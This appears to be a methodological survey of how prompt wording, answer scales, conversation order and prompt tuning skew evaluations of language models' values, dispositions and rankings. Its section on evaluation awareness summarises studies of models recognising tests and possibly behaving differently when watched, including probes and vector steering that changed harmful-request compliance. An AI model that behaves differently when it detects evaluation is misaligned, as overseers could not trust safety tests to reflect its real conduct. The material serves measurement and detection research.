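A survey can also produce a preference by not offering "no preference" as an answer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two scales. GPT-4o again preferred some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

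Khan and colleagues attribute the forced choices to the question format. That is plausible, but the neutral answers could also come from training, since developers have good reason to teach a model to answer neutrally. A slight leaning might still matter in a task where the model has to choose. Together, the two results support only the claim that GPT-4o has a leaning when forced to choose and reports none when it can decline.

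They also tested less direct questions. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. The experiment covered six cultural dimensions and four changes of method:

- rating two letters against each other or each one separately
- using a scale with four, five or six points
- giving the model the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach
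- asking for reasons before the rating

Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 13 had an effect significant at the 1 percent level. Ratings about accepting hierarchy changed significantly only with the number of points on the scale. Some of the changes may be reasonable responses to a different task, because a hiring manager and a job applicant may prefer different letters.

The wording of a prompt also affects how well a model seems to imitate a culture. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the models' answers differed from human answers 6.14 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised using human answers to half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. The models still did badly, but much of the original gap was due to the prompt.

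Khan and colleagues conclude that a narrow test can give almost any picture of a model's cultural values. They recommend that researchers register their methods before running the test and look for changes that would overturn the result. They do not claim such surveys are always invalid.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Testers often ask a whole questionnaire in one conversation, so that each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The test used 3,600 ordered pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured

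log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds of "Yes" are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". If the probability of "Yes" is 0.6 after a first "Yes" and 0.5 after a first "No", the difference in log-odds is about 0.41. A positive difference means that the second answer tends to match the first.

In 21 of the 22 models, the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points. In 15 models, a first "Yes" made "No" more likely for most pairs of questions. The two answers tended to agree in the three base models, and less so in their instruction-tuned versions.

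Some carry-over from one answer to the next makes sense. Someone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Its second answer followed the first in 12 percent of pairs when the system prompt asked it to act as a survey respondent, and in 81 percent when the prompt described a helpful assistant.

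Removing one direction from the models' internal vectors eliminated at least 83 percent of the effect in every model, but in a few it also changed many answers to questions asked on their own. A tester can avoid the problem more simply by starting a new conversation for each question. If the questions have to share a conversation, their order should vary between runs.

### A measure that survives some rewordings

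Not every measure of a model's dispositions depends on the exact wording. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how readily models recommend an action. Each question describes something in an abnormal state and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. If the state is v steps from normal and the tool changes it by m steps, the evidence for using the tool is

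E = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to 0, so E is 2. In a dangerously wet room at 3, the same humidifier makes matters worse and E is −2. The study then fits the curve

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

Here *a* measures how well the model distinguishes helpful actions from harmful ones, and τ is the amount of evidence at which it recommends the action half the time. A model with a high τ needs more evidence to recommend acting.

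Dong and colleagues reworded the question in five ways that kept the meaning of "Yes", for example by asking whether the tool is "the right tool". The ranking of 16 models by τ correlated with the original ranking at 0.77 to 0.96, and at least 15 models remained reluctant under every rewording. These results are much more stable than those for reversed survey scales.

They then used three wordings that reverse the meaning of "Yes", such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" Seven models remained reluctant under all three. Four appeared eager to act under all three, and the other five gave mixed or unclear results. To explain the reversals, Dong and colleagues split τ into a real threshold t and a preference b for the word "No":

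- τ with the original wording = t + b
- τ with the reversed wordings = t − b

The threshold is therefore the average of the two values, and the preference for "No" is half their difference.

| Model | τ, original | τ, reversed | Threshold t | Preference for "No", b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |

With the original wording, the two models look equally reluctant. But GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" both when asked whether using the tool was wise and when asked whether it was a mistake. Evidence scores run only from −3 to 3, so only the negative sign of the model's −4.28 value is reliable. The sign is enough to show that its apparent caution was a habit of answering "No".

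Even a stable ranking may apply to only one kind of question. Across 18 models, τ was almost uncorrelated with reluctance to call a software tool or to ask for missing information on two other benchmarks. The ability to tell helpful from harmful actions carried over better, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of four benchmarks.

### Evaluation awareness or benchmark formatting

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, a safety test will misrepresent how it behaves in ordinary use. To look for evaluation awareness, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. But test prompts tend to look like multiple-choice questions and ordinary requests like chat, so the probe may have learned only the difference in format.

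Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design. One factor was context, meaning whether a prompt came from a test or from a user. The other was format, either that of a benchmark or that of casual text. The prompts for the four combinations came from different places:

- Test prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
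- Test prompts in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.
- User prompts in casual format came from shared ChatGPT conversations.
- User prompts in benchmark format were requests from those conversations that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

An ordinary probe was trained on only the benchmark questions and the casual user prompts, as in earlier work. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted context. The figures show how often each probe labelled prompts as tests, based on vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

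| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary probe detected formatting. Switching to benchmark format raised its rate of "test" labels by 97 percentage points, averaged over the two contexts. Switching from a user prompt to a test prompt raised it by 2 points, averaged over the two formats. The same changes raised the second probe's rate by 3 and 96 points, respectively. Length can't explain the ordinary probe's success, because Devbunova matched the lengths of its training prompts. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without the benchmark structure had almost no effect, so the probe responded to structure rather than formality.

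The second probe recovered a real signal that doesn't depend on format, but the signal may not be awareness of a test. All the casual test prompts came from MuTual and all the user prompts from one collection of conversations. The probe was tested on more prompts from the same sources, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. It also labelled none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of safety tests, as tests. This result is not decisive, because those prompts resemble requests from users, but a general detector of tests should have detected some of them. A better check would leave one source out of the training and test the probe on it.

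### What models report and what their vectors contain

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models directly whether a prompt came from a test. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. On chat transcripts, the best of 37 models reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

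The best result on Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from context, was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance level. Most of the apparent awareness of being tested in these two models was recognition of a format.

The models' internal vectors contained information that was missing from their answers. In another test, models had to judge whether a situation involved oversight by their developer. Rewriting the questions lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe of its internal vectors still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the rewrites kept the subject of each question, so the probe may have relied on that.

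Changing the vectors directly gives better evidence that the signal affects behaviour. Nayan and colleagues pushed the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, at three layers, along the direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while pushing along random directions had no such effect. The model became less safe when pushed towards "test", the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when watched.

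The effects of messages about testing are also hard to interpret. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Both messages may simply make a request seem more serious. The scoring method mattered here too, as 21 of 140 combinations of model and message showed significant effects when an LLM judge scored the responses, but only one did with a keyword search.

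Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between them was significant. In that one, models that were better at recognising tests in chat transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently. A high score on one measure is therefore little reason to expect a high score on another.

### Separating a trait from a format

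A tester who wants to claim that a model holds an opinion or has a disposition can use the following procedure:

1. Write down the claim, the layouts and the scoring method before running the test. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the layout that gives the most striking result.
2. Vary content and format independently, so that every kind of content appears in every format. Calculate the effect of each as for the probes above. If the format has the larger effect, the test mainly measures format.
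3. Use each option order equally often, and include questions on which "No" means what "Yes" means on the others. Look at the results for each version before averaging them.
4. Run the questions with and without a neutral option, each in a new conversation.
5. Add open-ended questions. They have no option numbers or order to favour, though someone has to classify the answers, and an LLM judge should do this without knowing which version of the prompt produced them. Dong and colleagues used a related check after training models to act more readily. On yes-or-no tests, models trained only to favour "Yes" changed as much or more. On two tests without a "Yes" option, the models trained to act changed more, so their training had affected more than a preference for one word.
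6. Repeat some prompts unchanged to measure random variation, and try the test on material from a new source.
7. Call the result a trait only if its direction survives all of these changes. To claim that one model has more of the trait than another, check that the ranking survives as well. If the result holds for only one kind of question, limit the claim to that kind.

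## Comparing models and methods fairly

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 1,000 questions, using three prompts that mean the same thing, and gets these accuracies in percent:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 62 | 71 |
| 3 | 66 | 67 |
| Average | 66 | 66 |

A tester who ran only prompt 1 would report that A leads by 10 points, and one who ran only prompt 2 would report that B leads by 9. Either lead would pass a significance test. If exactly one of the models is right on 20 percent of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 points. That figure accounts for chance in which questions are in the test, but not in which prompt the tester wrote.

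The equal averages don't prove that the models are equally good either. A's lead over B is 10, −9 and −1 points on the three prompts, which gives a standard deviation of 9.5 and a standard error of 5.5 for the average lead. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 90 prompts. The example is exaggerated, but Sclar and colleagues did find clear reversals between two LLaMA-2 models in about one case in seven.

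### Four rules for comparing models

The same table supports four different conclusions, depending on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt (prompt 1) | 70 | 60 | A by 10 | Performance with that prompt |
| Average over shared prompts | 66 | 66 | Tie | What people can expect if they write their own prompts |
| Worst case | 62 | 60 | A by 2 | How much an unlucky prompt can hurt |
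| Each model's own best prompt | 70 | 71 | B by 1 | What a developer can get by tuning the prompt |

Testing every model with the same prompt takes little effort and is easy to repeat. HELM, a benchmarking framework from Stanford, uses simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". This goal is reasonable, but a shared prompt can still favour one model.

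*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gives an extreme case. Six models rated the research quality of 2,780 journal articles with 58 similar prompts, and the study measured how well each set of ratings agreed with an expert's. The prompts that worked best for Gemma 3 tended to work worst for ChatGPT 4.1-mini, with a correlation between −0.60 and −0.68. For example, mentioning that the model would see only the title and abstract helped ChatGPT but hurt Gemma. Testing both models with the prompt that worked best for one would have put the other at a disadvantage.

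An average is less affected by one badly chosen prompt, but it still depends on which prompts are included. Adding ten near-copies of prompt 1 would put A ahead again. The worst-case score never rises as the tester adds prompts, so it can be compared only between models tested on the same set. A low percentile, which PromptEval can estimate, is steadier than the worst case.

### The case for tuning the prompt for each model

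A company choosing a model for a product will tune the prompt before launch, so it may pick the wrong model if it compares scores from an untuned prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on five models from 2024, using three public benchmarks and five internal tasks from the software company SAP. For each model and task, GPT-4o criticised the outputs and rewrote the instruction. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher on validation items.

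They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average Kendall's τ was 0.23, so only about six of the ten possible pairs of the five models kept their order. On GSM8K, Model B led before tuning with 85.0 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Model D. After tuning, Model D led with 93.0 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for Model B.

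Some of D's gain came from the scoring fault that Cheng and colleagues found, in which the scoring program records the last number in the output as the answer. In one case D correctly answered that 91 trees were left "after 10 years", but the program recorded 10. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the answer at the end, so a better scoring program might have produced much of the gain without tuning.

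The average τ probably also overstates how much tuning reorders models. On one benchmark, four of the five models started between 95.0 and 97.4 percent on 500 questions, so their order was partly luck. Two internal tests had only 61 and 74 items, and Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once. For all five models, the tuned score listed for MMLU is identical to the one for GSM8K, which must be an error. The test set for turning requests into database queries included the items used for tuning. The largest single change, Model B's rise from 24.6 to 73.1 on extracting data from delivery notes, is harder to dismiss. The original prompt had led the model to return empty values.

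Newer models show a similar effect. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on chess puzzles, with 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move. All eight models started with the same one-sentence instruction, and six optimisers then rewrote it, added solved puzzles, or did both. The table shows the three strongest models.

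| Model | Original prompt | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No improvement |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% |

Flash Lite's gain is solid, because three other optimisers also raised its score by 6 to 7 points. Its first place is less certain, because it leads Muse Spark by about six puzzles, and choosing the best of six optimisers by test score makes each model look slightly better than it is. Still, Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much per call as the other two with the original prompt, so a buyer who saw only the untuned scores could have paid much more for no benefit. Four of the eight models had no significant gain from any optimiser.

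### How much a better shared prompt would fix

Tuning each model separately may be unnecessary if the only problem is that the shared prompt is poor. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt: HELM's original, the same instruction in a different layout, a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts from two optimisers. The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt.

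On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0 percent with the original prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude scored 35.3 percent and o3 Mini 34.7 percent. A shared prompt that asked for reasoning gave nearly the same result, with Claude at 35.3 percent and o3 Mini at 34.2 percent. With that shared prompt, GPT-4o also scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K, as it did when each model had its best prompt.

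Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the reasoning instruction raised accuracy from 61.4 to 66.2 percent, and the optimisers reached only 66.3. Because o3 Mini reasons before it answers whatever the prompt, tests with the original prompt compared a reasoning model with models that mostly answered directly, which caused much of the unfairness. Before running an optimiser, a tester should check that the shared prompt lets every model reason and that the scoring program can parse every model's answers.

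### What tuning costs

The chess study cost about $800 for 141 optimisation runs and the evaluations. In the HELM study, no run cost more than $10. Tuned prompts also make every later call more expensive. The two optimisers inserted examples, which added more than 1,700 tokens to each prompt on average, while the reasoning instruction and its layout added 164.

Optimisers also do not reliably find a model's best prompt, so a score reported with a "best" prompt reflects only the best one that a particular search found. In the chess study, the best prompt tuned on DeepSeek V4 Pro's own puzzles raised its average from 14.5 to 16.3 percent. A prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a much weaker model that only picks from a list of moves, raised DeepSeek's average to 17.6 percent. But the prompt tuned for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

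### Choosing a prompt from a few labelled cases

Someone with few labelled examples may not be able to pick a good prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho tested this in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) by having nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had about 12 candidate prompts, and the tester had only five labelled examples.

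The researchers chose the prompt by cross-validation. For each candidate, they put four of the five examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been left out once. They then kept the candidate with the best total. The chosen prompts did only slightly better than the average prompt and 5 to 7 points worse than the best one. *Ask Me in a Different Way*, a news summary of the paper, gives approximate figures for the largest GPT-3: 55 percent with the chosen prompt, 54 with the average one and 60 with the best.

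The average gain was small, and across model sizes the chosen prompt had about a 27 percent chance of lowering accuracy by roughly 13 percent compared with the average prompt. With the largest GPT-3 model, it beat the average prompt only half the time. Using up to 40 labelled examples didn't reliably help.

Perez and colleagues used the same 120 or so test items to identify the best prompt and to measure its accuracy, so luck could account for some of its lead. This doesn't affect the comparison between the chosen prompt and the average one. They tested old base models, and newer models may vary less between prompts. But five cases would still be too few to distinguish prompts whose true scores differ by several points.

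Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 items from GSM8K and MMLU. Even with 200 items, the five samples produced three to five different top-scoring prompts. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, every sample had a different top-scoring prompt.

The overall rankings agreed much more closely than the top-ranked prompts did. On GSM8K with 200 items, Mistral's rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, yet three different prompts came first. Small samples can therefore identify clearly bad prompts while leaving the order of the good ones to chance. This matters little to someone who only needs a good prompt, but claiming that one prompt is the best requires more evidence.

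The results for GSM8K may partly reflect answer format. Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 30 percent there, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 84 percent in the prompt-repetition experiments by Widjaja and colleagues. Some prompts or output settings probably produced answers that the scoring program could not read.

To make selection more reliable, Du and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each prompt's average score:

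average − z × (standard deviation / √K)

Here K is the number of samples, and z sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that over five samples one prompt averages 70 with a standard deviation of 6, and another averages 69 with a standard deviation of 2. With z = 1, the prompts score 67.3 and 68.1, so the rule picks the second. In 18 tests on samples left out of the selection, the rule did better than the plain average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. The rule is harmless, but there is little evidence that it solves the problem.

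### Unequal effort on an embedding leaderboard

Tuning is most misleading when only one competitor has done it. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studied this on MTEB, a collection of tests for embedding models. MTEB gives each model that accepts instructions one instruction per task, and developers may supply their own.

The study covered six open models and eleven English datasets for search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity. For each dataset, three language models wrote 15 instructions each. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen checked the instructions by hand and removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 per dataset. They then ranked the six models by Borda count, a voting method that gives a model more points the higher it places on each dataset and adds up the points.

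| Instructions | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Default instructions for every model | KaLM and Qwen3 take the top two places, e5-large is third, and three BGE models take the last three |
| The best for one model, the defaults for the rest | bge-large rises from fifth to third, passing e5-large |
| The best for one model, the worst for the rest | Any of the six can come first, including bge-small, which is last by default |

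In the second row, a team tries several instructions while building a model and publishes the one that worked. MTEB's rules allow this, and a developer could do it without meaning to mislead anyone. Most of the models did have published scores above their median across the instructions. On three datasets, however, the BGE models' published scores were far below what most instructions gave, so their default instructions had put them at a disadvantage.

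The third row is an upper limit, since nobody controls every competitor's instructions on a public leaderboard. But researchers who compare a new model with older ones in a paper do control the instructions for every model. In the opening example, prompt 1 is A's best and B's worst. A's developer could choose it simply because it worked well for A, and would then report a lead of 10 points.

Neither scenario tests the fair comparison, in which every model gets its best instruction, so it is unclear how much the ranking would change under it. A small difference in score can also move a model a full place in the ranking. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the instruction. The sensitivity also has an advantage for users, because trying a few instructions takes almost no effort and could raise a score by up to 10 points.

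### How to compare tuned models

If the comparison is meant to show what each model can do with a tuned prompt, the tester can make it reasonably fair as follows:

1. Split the labelled items into three parts: one for writing prompts and drawing examples, one for choosing between prompts, and one for the final score.
2. Give every model the same starting prompts, the same optimiser, and the same number of candidates and calls. Keep the original prompt among the candidates, because optimisation can make a model worse.
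3. Choose each model's prompt on the second part only.
4. Run the chosen prompts once on the third part. Going back to change a prompt after seeing that score turns the test items into tuning items.
5. Repeat the search with different random seeds and splits, and report the variation.

The second part has to be large enough. If two prompts give different results on 10 percent of items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.2 points with 100 items, so only a gap of more than about 6 points is clearly real. With 1,000 items, a gap of 2 points is enough. Aali and colleagues kept the optimisers away from the test items, but on MMLU-Pro they had only 35 items for tuning and 35 for choosing. One optimiser lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on that benchmark from 64.7 to 56.5 percent. They also used test scores to pick the best kind of prompt for each model, a choice that should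 be made in step 3.

Equal effort is hard to define exactly, because the same 200 calls cost more on one model than on another and an optimiser may work better with some models. For a public leaderboard, the average over a shared set of varied prompts is therefore the safer main result, with tuned scores in a separate column. A company with one task and enough labelled cases should give more weight to the tuned scores.

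### Crediting a new method for choosing examples

Comparisons of methods have the same weakness, because papers often test a new way of choosing examples on one template and compare it with results from another. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested two such methods, ITM and Z-ICL, on a range of base models and four classification tasks, using ten random templates for each of three random seeds. ITM uses a small trained model to find examples that convey the task well. Z-ICL, from Lyu and colleagues, retrieves similar unlabelled texts and gives them random labels.

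With four examples, ITM usually beat random choice on average, but its scores varied widely between templates. Z-ICL was steadier but usually did worse than random choice. The comparison was somewhat unfair to both methods. Z-ICL is meant for use without labelled data, whereas the random examples had correct labels. ITM's examples came from a model trained with GPT-2 Large, and Voronov and colleagues reused them for all the larger models to save computation.

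They also showed why it is unsafe to tune a template on one method and reuse it for another. They ranked 30 templates under three ways of scoring labels: ordinary likelihood scoring, contextual calibration, and scoring in reverse, from label to input. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of templates in both top tens by the number in at least one. Two top tens drawn at random would score about 0.2. The averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.54, so in some cases a good template for one scoring method was barely more likely than any other template to be good for another.

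Voronov and colleagues consider a comparison reliable if it averages each method over several templates or gives each method its own best template. To credit a gain to a new example-selection method, a researcher also has to control the other choices in the prompt.

| Control | What can look like a better method without it |
|---|---|
| Same example pool | A larger pool, better labels, or duplicates of test items |
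| Same number of examples | The benefit of showing more examples |
| Same rule for order, or an average over several orders | A lucky order, or a helpful example in the last position |
| Same set of templates | A template that suits the new method |
| Same scoring program or judge | Answers that the program finds easier to read |
| Same tuning budget | Luck from trying more settings |
| Same number of model calls per answer | The benefit of extra computation |
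| Several random draws for the baseline | One unlucky set of random examples |
| More than one model and task | A quirk of one model or dataset |

A random baseline can mislead if it uses only one set of examples. In the KATE experiments on film reviews, one of the five random sets scored 7 points below the next lowest. A new method could score slightly below the other four sets and still beat that one by 6 points. Researchers who drew only one of the five sets would have a one-in-five chance of reporting this as a large improvement.

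Extra tuning can make a method look better than it is. If a researcher tries ten settings of a new method, all with a true accuracy of 70 percent, on separate samples of 1,000 items, the best score will on average be about 2.2 points too high by chance. A baseline tested only once doesn't benefit in this way. Testing the winning setting on new items removes the advantage.

Perez and colleagues show that tuning on extra labelled data can change how methods rank. ADAPET, a method for training a model on 32 labelled examples, had the best published average on a set of eight language tasks, 77.3. Its developers had used additional labelled data to decide when to stop training and to choose other settings. When Perez and colleagues chose two of these settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples alone, the average fell to 73.0, below the published scores of two older methods, 74.1 and 76.8.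 The published scores therefore could not establish that ADAPET was an advance. The older methods may also have benefited from tuning on extra data, so the comparison doesn't prove that they are better.

Comparisons should control for computation because combining several answers usually helps whatever the method. When Voronov and colleagues averaged a model's label probabilities over five templates, Falcon-40B's accuracy on film reviews with two random examples rose from 79 to 93 percent. In the study of journal ratings, Llama 4 Scout's ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.40 for its best single prompt and at 0.45 when averaged over all 58 prompts. Combining answers creates a stronger system that uses more computation, whereas averaging the scores of separate prompts only describes how one system performs. A method that makes five calls per answer should therefore be compared with a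 baseline that also makes five calls and combines the results.

Once the controls are in place, the tester should compare the two methods within each template and set of items, then average the differences, as with the two models at the start. If the columns there showed results for a new method and for random examples, the average gain would be zero, even though the method won by 10 points with one template. Reporting how many templates and models show a gain makes clear whether the advantage is general.

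### What to report

Details that seem too small to mention can be as large as the differences between models. Zhu and colleagues found that versions of the same AIME problems differ in how they describe the figures, and that this alone changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Some evaluation programs always put the correct answer to a GPQA question in position A. Moving it, or reordering the options, mostly changed scores by more than 5 points. A report should therefore state:

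- **Model:** the exact version, the reasoning setting, the temperature and the output limit.
- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt tried, including rejected ones, and the rule for choosing between them.
- **Examples:** their number, pool, selection method, order and position, and the number of random draws.
- **Test items:** the dataset version, the number of items, the order of answer options, and any check for duplicates in the pool.
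- **Scoring:** the program or judge, the judge's own prompt, and the share of answers it could not read.
- **Tuning:** the labelled items, calls and money spent on each model or method, and how many times anyone ran the final test.
- **Results:** the score for each prompt, the average and spread, and the difference between the competitors on the same prompts and items, with its uncertainty.
- **Cost:** the number of calls and tokens per answer.
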